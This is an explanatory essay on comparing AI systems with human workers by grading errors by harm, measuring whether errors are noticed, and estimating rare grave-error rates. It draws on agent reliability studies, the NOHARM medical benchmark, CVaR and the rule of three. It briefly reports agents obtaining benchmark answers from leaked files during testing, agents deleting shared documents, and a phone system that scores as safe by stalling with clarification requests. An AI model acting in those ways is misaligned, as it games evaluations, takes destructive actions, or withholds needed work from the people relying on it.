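# Judging whether AI can replace people by the severity of its errors and its ability to notice them

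## Why average accuracy is not enough to decide who does the job

An organisation deciding whether to give a person's job to an AI system usually compares the two by average accuracy, the share of cases each handles correctly, which counts every error the same. That comparison is enough for much work, but it is a poor guide in jobs where a few possible mistakes can injure a patient or ruin a client, because average accuracy doesn't measure how bad the errors are or whether anybody catches them before they do harm. Another method is to grade errors by harm, estimate how often the worst ones occur, measure whether the system notices them, and compare the results with those of the people it would replace.

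Suppose that in 10,000 cases a person makes 500 errors and an AI system makes 300. The person is 95% accurate and the system 97%, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would give the system the job. But 5 of the person's errors and 10 of the system's are grave, meaning that they can cause serious or irreversible harm. The organisation fixes the definition of a grave error for the role in advance, because someone who has already seen the errors can draw the line to suit the candidate they prefer. The person notices 3 of their 5 grave errors in time, which leaves 2. The choice depends largely on how many of its 10 the system would notice, which nobody can tell from the accuracy figures.

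### The argument in steps

Errors differ in the harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary agents that manage files. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Both agents complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames folders or misplaces files, which takes seconds to fix. The second twice permanently deletes documents from a shared drive, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild. An office manager would not treat the two as interchangeable, even though their accuracy is the same. Real agents' failures also seem to vary widely in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes severity as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The risk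 from rare but very bad outcomes is usually called tail risk.

Average accuracy hides these differences. In the running example, the system's 5 extra grave errors lower its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, while its 205 fewer minor errors raise it by 2.05, so it scores 2 points higher overall. The more accurate candidate would also let fewer grave errors through if grave errors made up the same fraction of everyone's errors and everyone caught the same share of them. In the example, they make up 1% of the person's errors and about 3.3% of the system's. The argument against relying on accuracy therefore assumes that the mix of errors or the chance of catching them differs between the people and the system in a given job, and this has to be checked empirically. An employer with good evidence that neither differs can rely on accuracy.

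An error does less harm if whoever made it notices in time. A clerk who sends a payment to the wrong account, realises it and recalls the payment before it clears has prevented most of the harm. Self-detection means noticing one's own error, without being told of it, early enough to prevent the harm. An AI system that flags its work as doubtful can correct it, abstain (decline to answer or act because of uncertainty) or escalate (pass the case to a person). The drawback is false alarms, which are correct pieces of work that the system flags as doubtful. A system that flagged all 10,000 cases would catch every grave error but would not complete any of the work itself.

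It follows that an employer should judge a replacement on undetected grave errors as well as on the average. An undetected grave error is one that neither its maker nor any check catches before it does harm. Where there is no check besides the maker's own, the number of them is

U = G × (1 − s),

where G is the number of grave errors and s the share that their maker notices in time. For the person this gives 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2. For the system it gives 10 × (1 − s), which comes down to 2 only when s reaches 0.8. If the system noticed its grave errors at the person's own rate, 6 in 10, it would let 4 through, twice as many as the person. It has to notice 8 to draw level and 9 to come out ahead, so a system that makes more grave errors than a person has to be correspondingly better at noticing them.

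Average accuracy still matters here. Avoiding 205 minor errors is a benefit, and its size depends on the severity weight, which is the number of minor errors that one error of a given kind counts for. Reviewers may also catch some of what the maker misses, though automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make them less effective than their role implies. The figures for the person should come from a human baseline, the measured performance of the people who do the job now, under their real conditions. Even those who hold that an AI system only needs to beat the average person have to decide which measure of performance to use.

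### Where people err and where models err

People and AI systems make errors in different places, which is one reason to doubt that they have the same mix of errors or the same chance of catching them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes human errors as coming at the edges of what a person knows. These errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also increase with fatigue and distraction, which employers can foresee. And people often admit what they don't know, so someone who is bad at calculus tends to answer calculus questions with "I don't know". In this account, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects. A model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and it states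 wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

Schneier and Sanders say that AI errors differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity. Their essay therefore doesn't support the idea that AI systems make graver errors than people do, but it does bear on how errors are detected. Hospital staff count surgical instruments and casinos rotate their dealers because experience has taught them where people make mistakes. Checks designed around those mistakes can easily miss an error that might turn up anywhere, and a model whose wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones gives a reviewer no hint of where to look. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models towards errors that people find more intelligible. They also suggest inventing new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, though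 a person would not tolerate such repetition. They concede that some of the weirdness also appears in people, whose answers to opinion polls change with the phrasing.

The essay argues from examples, and its claim about confidence has held up only partly since January 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of hard factual questions, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The benchmark penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that always guessed would have a rate close to 100%, and one that always admitted ignorance would have a rate of 0. In late 2025 only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best reached 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's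 *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops the questions that had become too easy. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%.

Not every later model has moved that way. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's less accurate Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now leads on accuracy with 68%, but is third by net score, with 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it does not get right. The frequency of confident errors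 now varies by model, and an employer can measure it, but not by looking at accuracy alone. These are also short factual questions with nothing at stake, and declining to answer one is much easier than noticing halfway through a job that an earlier step was a grave mistake.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the fullest test of this kind on agents that work through many steps. They first surveyed how industries where failures can kill, such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, judge their equipment, and found that the same four concerns recur under different names.

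| Dimension | Practice in safety-critical engineering | What the study measures in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time | Whether repeated runs of a task end alike, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Car and aviation tests include failed sensors and extreme conditions | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
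| Predictability | Nuclear risk assessors model thousands of ways to fail and estimate the odds of each | Whether an agent's stated confidence fits its results |
| Safety | The US aviation regulator aims at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breaches do |

They turned these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months from early 2024. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. The Princeton team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the team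 reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After finishing, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the record for broken rules.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. In the results published online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.69 and 0.85. Part of that contrast comes from the scales, since a score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise. Between those two agents, the share of failed tasks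 falls by about three quarters and the shortfall from perfect reliability by about half, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

The dimensions also changed unevenly. Most agents now cope well with a crashed tool or a garbled response, but many still have trouble when someone rephrases the request. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

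The results on predictability, which cover calibration and discrimination, matter most for deciding who should do a job. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing at random would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. An agent can have either property without the other. If the AI system in the running example reported 97% confidence in all 10,000 cases, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be no help in finding the 300 errors, let alone the 10 grave ones.

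Recent models are clearly better calibrated. Their discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has got worse. Across both benchmarks, the tracker's most accurate agent scores 0.54 for discrimination, which is hardly better than chance and slightly below the least accurate agent's 0.57. GPT-5.5 scores 0.74, close to the table's best of 0.75, yet it tends to guess on the Artificial Analysis questions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can express useful doubt when asked afterwards and still not act on it unprompted. The metric also treats all failures alike, so an agent could score high by doubting its many trivial mistakes while remaining sure of the few that matter.

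One of the consistency scores has changed since the draft. It is meant to range from 0, when half the attempts at a task succeed and half fail, to 1, when every attempt ends the same way. Several readers pointed out that the original formula overstated the variation between runs, so every task with both successes and failures scored 0. The corrected score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five now gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. An agent that fails all five gets 1, which makes some sense because an employer who knows which cases an agent always fails can send those cases to a person. Under the new formula, the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87.

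The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers during the test, sometimes from a file left accessible to them and sometimes from copies of the benchmark online. It blocked access to both before publishing the final results.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of the violations that occur. Severe violations are rare, so an average can hide them, which is also why average accuracy is inadequate. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine if its safety score were averaged with the others. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that high scores elsewhere cannot make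 up for a decline in it.

Two agents in the tracker have similar accuracy and overall reliability but differ in safety. One completes 79.0% of its tasks and scores 0.86 on overall reliability, while the other completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. The first breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks, compared with about 1% for the second, and its violations are more harmful. Their safety scores are 0.97 and 1.00. The overall score leaves out safety, but even if safety were a fourth equal part of the average, this difference would change the gap between the two totals by less than 0.01.

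Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem, because that score is also an average over tasks. If every grave error in the running example counted at full severity, the AI's 10 would lower the score by 0.001 and the person's 5 would lower it by 0.0005. If no other errors counted, both candidates would score 1.00 after rounding to two decimals, as the tracker does. For a decision about a dangerous job, a count of the grave errors is more useful than any score between 0 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues also list among their study's limitations that a language model does the judging, that the choice of benchmarks is narrow, and that the agents on each benchmark use a single software set-up.

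If agents became accurate enough, the way they fail could stop mattering, since an agent that never fails is trivially consistent and can be certain of every answer while remaining perfectly calibrated. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this as one way they could be wrong. But they think that for high-stakes autonomous work, the nature of the failures would stop mattering only somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on the way there. The running example suggests that even 99.9% may not be enough. A system with that accuracy makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases, which is also the number of grave errors the 97% system makes. If all 10 were grave, the extra accuracy would have prevented none of the serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues also allow that reliability isn't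 necessarily rising slowly, even though it is rising more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they distrust that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The later results mostly repeat the pattern. Since the draft, the team has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All are noticeably more accurate than the models before them, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a reliability of 0.79 on what is evidently GAIA, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the customer-service tasks. The study includes no people doing the same tasks, so an employer can't use it to judge whether a reliability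 of 0.89 is better or worse than the staff's. As of late November 2026, Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Gemini 4 models. The Gemini 4 models abstain much more readily on factual questions, but the tracker doesn't yet show whether they are also better at telling their good work from their bad over a long task.

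## Grading errors by the harm they can do

Someone has to decide which errors are grave before an employer can count them. Most jobs need more than two grades, because many errors are worse than a typing mistake but less serious than a disaster. A severity scale starts with a list of the errors that anyone doing the job could make, including omissions. Several experts then rate each error separately, and the employer fixes the grades before testing any candidate. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM*. Their benchmark, NOHARM, which they substantially revised in 2026, grades what a model recommends, or fails to recommend, by the harm a patient could suffer.

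### Listing and rating the errors

The cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Wu and colleagues picked 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten further changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the right advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice stays the same.

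To find out what a model might recommend, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions in every case. They merged the 17,278 answers into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a blood count or starting a drug at a given dose, and physicians checked that each was plausible. A list of actions covers both errors of commission, where a model recommends something harmful, and errors of omission, where it leaves out something necessary. A list based on past complaints would probably miss many omissions, since patients rarely know which tests they should have been given.

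Three physicians rated every action without seeing one another's ratings. Their nine-point scale combines a standard method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. A 9 means that omitting the action could do severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. A 1 means that carrying it out could do severe harm, a 2 moderate harm and a 3 mild harm. Actions rated from 4 to 6 are of uncertain value and have no harm grade. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe; otherwise it drops by one grade.

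The three raters agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but this counts any ratings within two points of each other as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. A more useful figure for a severity scale is 84%, the share of actions on which all three raters gave the same rating or two matched and the third was one point off.

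No list of grading criteria is complete, and the errors it misses can be serious. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to medical questions, inserted one error into each, and graded both versions against the fixed criteria of three other medical benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was a tie. On the best benchmark, the measure of how often the original outscored the altered answer was only 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. The clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed strongly that wrong doses could change a patient's care, but the criteria were especially bad at catching them, because nobody writing a list in advance can foresee every wrong number. NOHARM may share this weakness. It gives half credit to an answer that names the right drug with a different dose or duration, so a dangerous overdose could pass as partly correct unless the list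 includes it. An employer can reduce the problem by having experts check a sample of the work for unlisted errors and having the raters grade those errors without knowing who made them.

The number of grades also affects the result. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to 10,000 factual questions, on a severity scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%. But in the upper part of the scale, the number of errors fell about 4.5-fold with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13-fold for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors were extreme. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by this rate of decline had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. Counting the errors in a well-defined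 worst grade is cruder than measuring the rate of decline, but probably a safer basis for a hiring decision.

Severity grades fixed in advance can still be wrong. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests whether models flag the synthetic patients who need prompt attention. The company, which makes clinical software, originally took its severity labels from a dataset that gives every patient with a given condition the same severity. In a later review of the medical literature, about two-thirds of the answers penalised under the old scoring were judged safe. For the current version, the company froze new rules and tested them on fresh cases against criteria it had set beforehand. The first trial failed on one group of cases and on agreement between reviewers, and the company dropped that group of cases before a second, mostly successful trial. An employer could test its own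 scale in a pilot on old cases, as long as it finishes correcting the scale before the real comparison begins.

### Turning the grades into a score

Models answer NOHARM's questions in free text, so an automatic grader built on two Google models picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list. Wu and colleagues compared the grader with three physicians on 1,410 labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.80 with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.78 with each other.

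The main score is a severity-weighted F1. Its first ingredient is precision, P, the weighted share of the model's listed recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. The other is recall, R, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain actions a third. Suppose that a patient needs two things, one whose omission could do severe harm and one whose omission could do mild harm. A model that recommends only the minor one has covered half the list, but its weighted recall is 1/25, or 4%. A model that recommends only the vital one gets 96%.

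Wu and colleagues searched many possible sets of weights and chose the lowest weights in a region where small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a reasonable way to keep a leaderboard steady, but it doesn't establish that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, which matters to any employer who uses that ratio.

### What NOHARM found

Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for recommending nothing. Several clinical tools that search medical references before answering did better than the general-purpose models.

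The comparison with doing nothing depends on counting omissions, because a system that never recommended anything would have a perfect record on a scale that recorded only harmful actions. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the 2025 version of NOHARM, which covered 31 models. Recommending actions at random gave 63.9%, so the make-up of the list explains part of the models' share but not all of it.

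Results can also depend on whether errors or cases are counted. In the same 2025 version, the two worst models each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, more than the 29 produced by doing nothing. But their errors were concentrated in fewer cases, and every model had a smaller share of cases with at least one severe error than doing nothing did. A second severe harm in the same plan may add little for a patient who has already suffered one, which is an argument for counting cases. Counting errors makes more sense if the errors are independent and each can do damage.

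These percentages don't measure how often patients come to harm. They can overstate harm because they are based on the assumption that a doctor follows the model's answer as a complete plan, and because the automatic grader, which Wu and colleagues describe as very strict, often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. They can also understate harm, because an error counts as severe only if all three raters say so, which moves some dangerous errors down a grade. The raters mostly had experience of academic hospitals and considered only medical harm. The cases were text-only outpatient questions, generally puzzling but not urgent, and the model couldn't look through the patient's records. The differences between models are probably more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

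### Physicians using AI, and AI reviewing AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including commercial AI products. The order varied between physicians, and the same automatic grader scored all 606 plans.

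AI assistance significantly improved the scores, although many physicians made little use of it. Those who wrote to the provided assistant sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan. Many physicians left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it. Inappropriate actions lower the score, so the extra length alone doesn't explain this gain. The gain suggests that the physicians and the model overlooked different things, and that an employer who replaced the physicians with the model would lose some of what the physicians catch.

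The study tested AI as an aid to physicians, not as a replacement for them. The 2025 version includes a small direct comparison, in which ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI. On a measure of safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower, so whether AI was safer depended on the model.

A second model can also review the first one's advice. The team tested models revising their own answers, revising another model's answer, and combining several independent answers. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse. Reviewing a different model's answer worked better than reviewing one's own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company. This fits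 with models from different developers making partly different errors.

### Three ways to combine the grades

The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which the employer multiplies the number of errors in each grade by its severity weight and adds up the results. In the running example, minor errors count for 1 and grave errors for w. The system makes 290 minor errors and 10 grave ones, and the person makes 495 and 5, so their totals over 10,000 cases are

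system: 290 + 10w
person: 495 + 5w.

The two totals are equal when 5w = 205, or w = 41. The person is the better choice if a grave error is worse than 41 minor ones, and the system is better if it is less bad than that. At NOHARM's ratio of 24 between severe and mild harm, the system would do less harm, with a total of 530 against the person's 615. It would also do less harm at the ratio of 7 that Cortico Health Technologies uses to weigh missing a serious case against escalating a harmless one. If minor errors are misspelt names and grave ones are deaths, a grave error seems far worse than 41 minor ones, and the person should keep the job.

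Weighting errors can also change how real models rank. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but scored 0.73 on the measure that takes the penalties into account. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered only 62% correctly but came first on that measure with 0.82. However, half the questions were ones a model should decline, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined far fewer of these than Gemini 3.6 Flash, so much of the gap comes from how rarely it abstained rather than how serious its errors were.

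The same penalties determine how sure a system should be before it answers. Lei and colleagues show that if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and a needless refusal scores −C, a system should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C) / (1 + L). When C is 2, it needs to be at least 50% sure to answer a question with L = 5, and about 93% sure when L = 41.

A weighted sum lets enough small improvements offset any number of grave errors. An employer who finds that unacceptable can set a hard limit on grave errors, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they keep safety out of their overall score. With a limit of 5 grave errors in 10,000 cases, the person passes and the system fails, whatever w is. But a candidate can meet a limit by doing very little. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a study of AI systems that handle phone calls, found that scoring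 by severity-weighted risk alone "rewards paralysis". One system asked for clarification in 73% of the calls that needed a protective response and ranked among the three safest, although it chose the right action only 9% of the time. A hard limit therefore needs to be combined with a minimum standard for completed work or a scale that counts omissions as errors, as NOHARM's does.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a compromise between the two. It comes from finance and is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. If L is the loss in a case and α is the share of cases to look at, then

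CVaR = the minimum over q of { q + E[max(L − q, 0)] / α },

where E means the average over all cases. The minimum falls where q is the loss at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses training models to do better in their worst cases, credits this form to Rockafellar and colleagues (2000).

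In the running example, the worst 1% is 100 cases. The person's worst 100 cases contain 5 grave errors and 95 minor ones, so with w = 41 the average loss is (205 + 95) / 100 = 3. The system's worst 100 contain 10 grave errors and 90 minor ones, so the average loss is 5. The two have equal weighted sums at this weight, but the person does much better on CVaR.

| Weight of a grave error | Weighted sum, person | Weighted sum, system | Worst 1%, person | Worst 1%, system |
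|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 530 | 360 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 24 | 615 | 530 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| 41 | 700 | 700 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 995 | 1,290 | 5.95 | 10.90 |

Lower figures are better throughout. At the 1% level the person wins at any weight above 1, because the person's extra minor errors mostly fall outside the worst 100 cases. But the result depends on what share of the worst cases the employer counts. The worst 5% is 500 cases, which include every error that either candidate makes. CVaR is then the weighted sum divided by 500, and the break-even weight is 41 again. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that when failures are rarer than the chosen share, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. A very narrow tail is no better. The worst 0.05% is five cases, all grave for both candidates, so the two tie. Choosing the share α is as much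 a judgement as choosing the weight w, and it's easier to overlook.

CVaR may also add less in practice than its supporters suggest. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Only one pair of neighbouring models swaps places when the models are ranked by their worst 5% instead of their mean, although the paper emphasises that similar averages can hide different tails. In that pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). *SHARP* also warns that some close neighbours are statistically indistinguishable. It proposes using CVaR as a hard limit that excludes any model above a set tolerance, which seems a better use for it than ranking.

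### Adding the chance of catching the error

All three methods count a grave error in full even when the person or AI that made it notices it in time. Engineers account for detection in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s and the car industry later adopted. A team lists every way a part or step can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A 10 for detectability means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

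The listing is valuable, and an employer could apply it to a job as easily as to a gearbox. The multiplication has drawn heavy criticism. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that could kill somebody, rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detectability, gets 60, the same score as a nuisance rated 3, 4 and 5. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that puts severity first.

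Multiplying is fine when the numbers are measured quantities. The number of undetected grave errors, G × (1 − s), multiplies a measured count of errors by a measured share, and an employer can multiply the result by a severity weight to get the expected harm. If errors that their maker notices in time do no harm, the person's total becomes 495 + 2w and the system's 290 + 10(1 − s)w. A system that notices none of its grave errors then does more harm than the person once w is above about 26. One that notices 6 in 10, as the person does, does more harm only when w is above about 103. One that notices 8 or more in 10 does less harm at every weight. The break-even weight of 41 therefore holds only when detection is left out, and a good measurement of s could matter more to the decision than a long argument about w.

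### Who sets the weight

Experts in a job know the likely consequences of an error, but that doesn't give them special authority on how many small harms are worth accepting to avoid a large one, which is a question about values. The people who would suffer the errors have a strong claim to be consulted, and so does whoever is legally responsible for them. Neither the company selling the system nor the staff whose jobs are at stake should alone set the weight given to severe errors, because the company has an interest in a low weight and the staff in a high one.

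People find it hard to put a number on an error's severity but fairly easy to compare errors. Lei and colleagues therefore had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm, then fitted a severity scale to the choices. Twenty-five people made the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. A model could draft a severity ranking for people to correct, but the agreement is too weak to rely on the model's ranking alone, particularly if a related model is being assessed for the job. People would also still have to set the weights, because a ranking doesn't determine how much more the most severe errors should count than the least severe.

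Grading should also penalize escalation. When Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for a needless refusal, the ranking of models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8 and was substantially different at 16 and above. A clinic with a doctor free to take the escalated cases could reasonably choose a different system from a clinic with a three-month waiting list.

Raters will disagree, and each way of handling this has a drawback. Under NOHARM's rule, an error that two physicians call severe and one calls moderate counts as moderate, so its weight falls from 24 to 8. This stops one alarmist from making an error count as severe, but it also lets one lenient rater overrule the other two. Cortico Health Technologies leaves out contentious cases, which makes the scoring cleaner but the test less like the job, where such cases still occur. Averaging the ratings avoids both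 problems, but the average can be a grade that no rater chose.

Graders can disagree about an error because harm is poorly defined, and an employer can settle such disagreements by writing a better definition. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of clinicians whether an inserted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the two agreed on 69.2% of the 117 answers. Most of the disagreement concerned four kinds of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, an extra unsupported diagnosis, and sending a patient to urgent care needlessly. Without those, agreement rose to 84%. An invented study, for example, can make a doctor more confident in a treatment that was right anyway, and whether that counts as harm depends on the definition.

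Disagreements about values will remain, but they don't always change the decision. In the running example, leaving out detection, a manager who sets w at 60 and a patients' representative who sets it at 5,000 both prefer the person. They would need to settle their difference only if one of them set w below 41.

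## Estimating how often the gravest errors happen

However much weight an employer gives grave errors, it still has to estimate how often they occur, and most tests are too small to show this. In the running example, the system makes a grave error in 0.1% of cases and the person in 0.05%. Over a test of 250 cases, the system has about a 78% chance of making none and the person about an 88% chance. The most likely result is that neither makes a grave error in the test, even though the system makes them twice as often as the person.

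Test sets also rarely have the same mix of cases as the job. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. Looking for faults favours hard and suspicious cases, while estimating the failure rate requires cases in the proportions found in the work. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, where about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. The mix matters for language models too. In earlier work that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its expected failure rate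 depended heavily on the mix of the two that a user was assumed to need.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system handles n cases without a grave error. If its true rate of grave errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

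p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster, when n is above 30. The table applies it to several test sizes, starting with 250, the size of a review stage in Utah's trial of AI prescribing.

| Cases without a grave error | 95% upper limit | Grave errors a year at that limit, 10,000 cases | Grave errors a year at that limit, 1 million cases |
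|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a grave error, and even at that rate a service handling a million cases a year could make 100 grave errors annually. It is fair to compare a system's total with the total for all the people who would otherwise do the work. In the running example, the system makes 1,000 grave errors over a million cases, and the staff it would replace make 500.

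When a test finds no errors, the upper limit depends only on the number of cases, so it should not be read as an estimate of the error rate. Two equally good systems with clean records over 250 and 1,250 cases get limits that differ fivefold. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule is awkward for comparing two treatments because it is no longer simple once either has a failure, and multiplying several upper limits together makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later decision calculations and prefers a full range of plausible rates based on existing knowledge. An employer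 could reasonably use 3/n to check whether a system meets a hard limit, but should not multiply it by a severity weight as if it were the expected number of errors.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one grave error and 6.3/n after two. Comparing two candidates takes even more cases. If the running example's counts of 10 and 5 came from a single test of 10,000 cases each, they would be fairly weak evidence that the system is worse. If the true rates were equal, the system would still make 10 or more of the 15 errors about 15% of the time. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 47,000 cases from each candidate.

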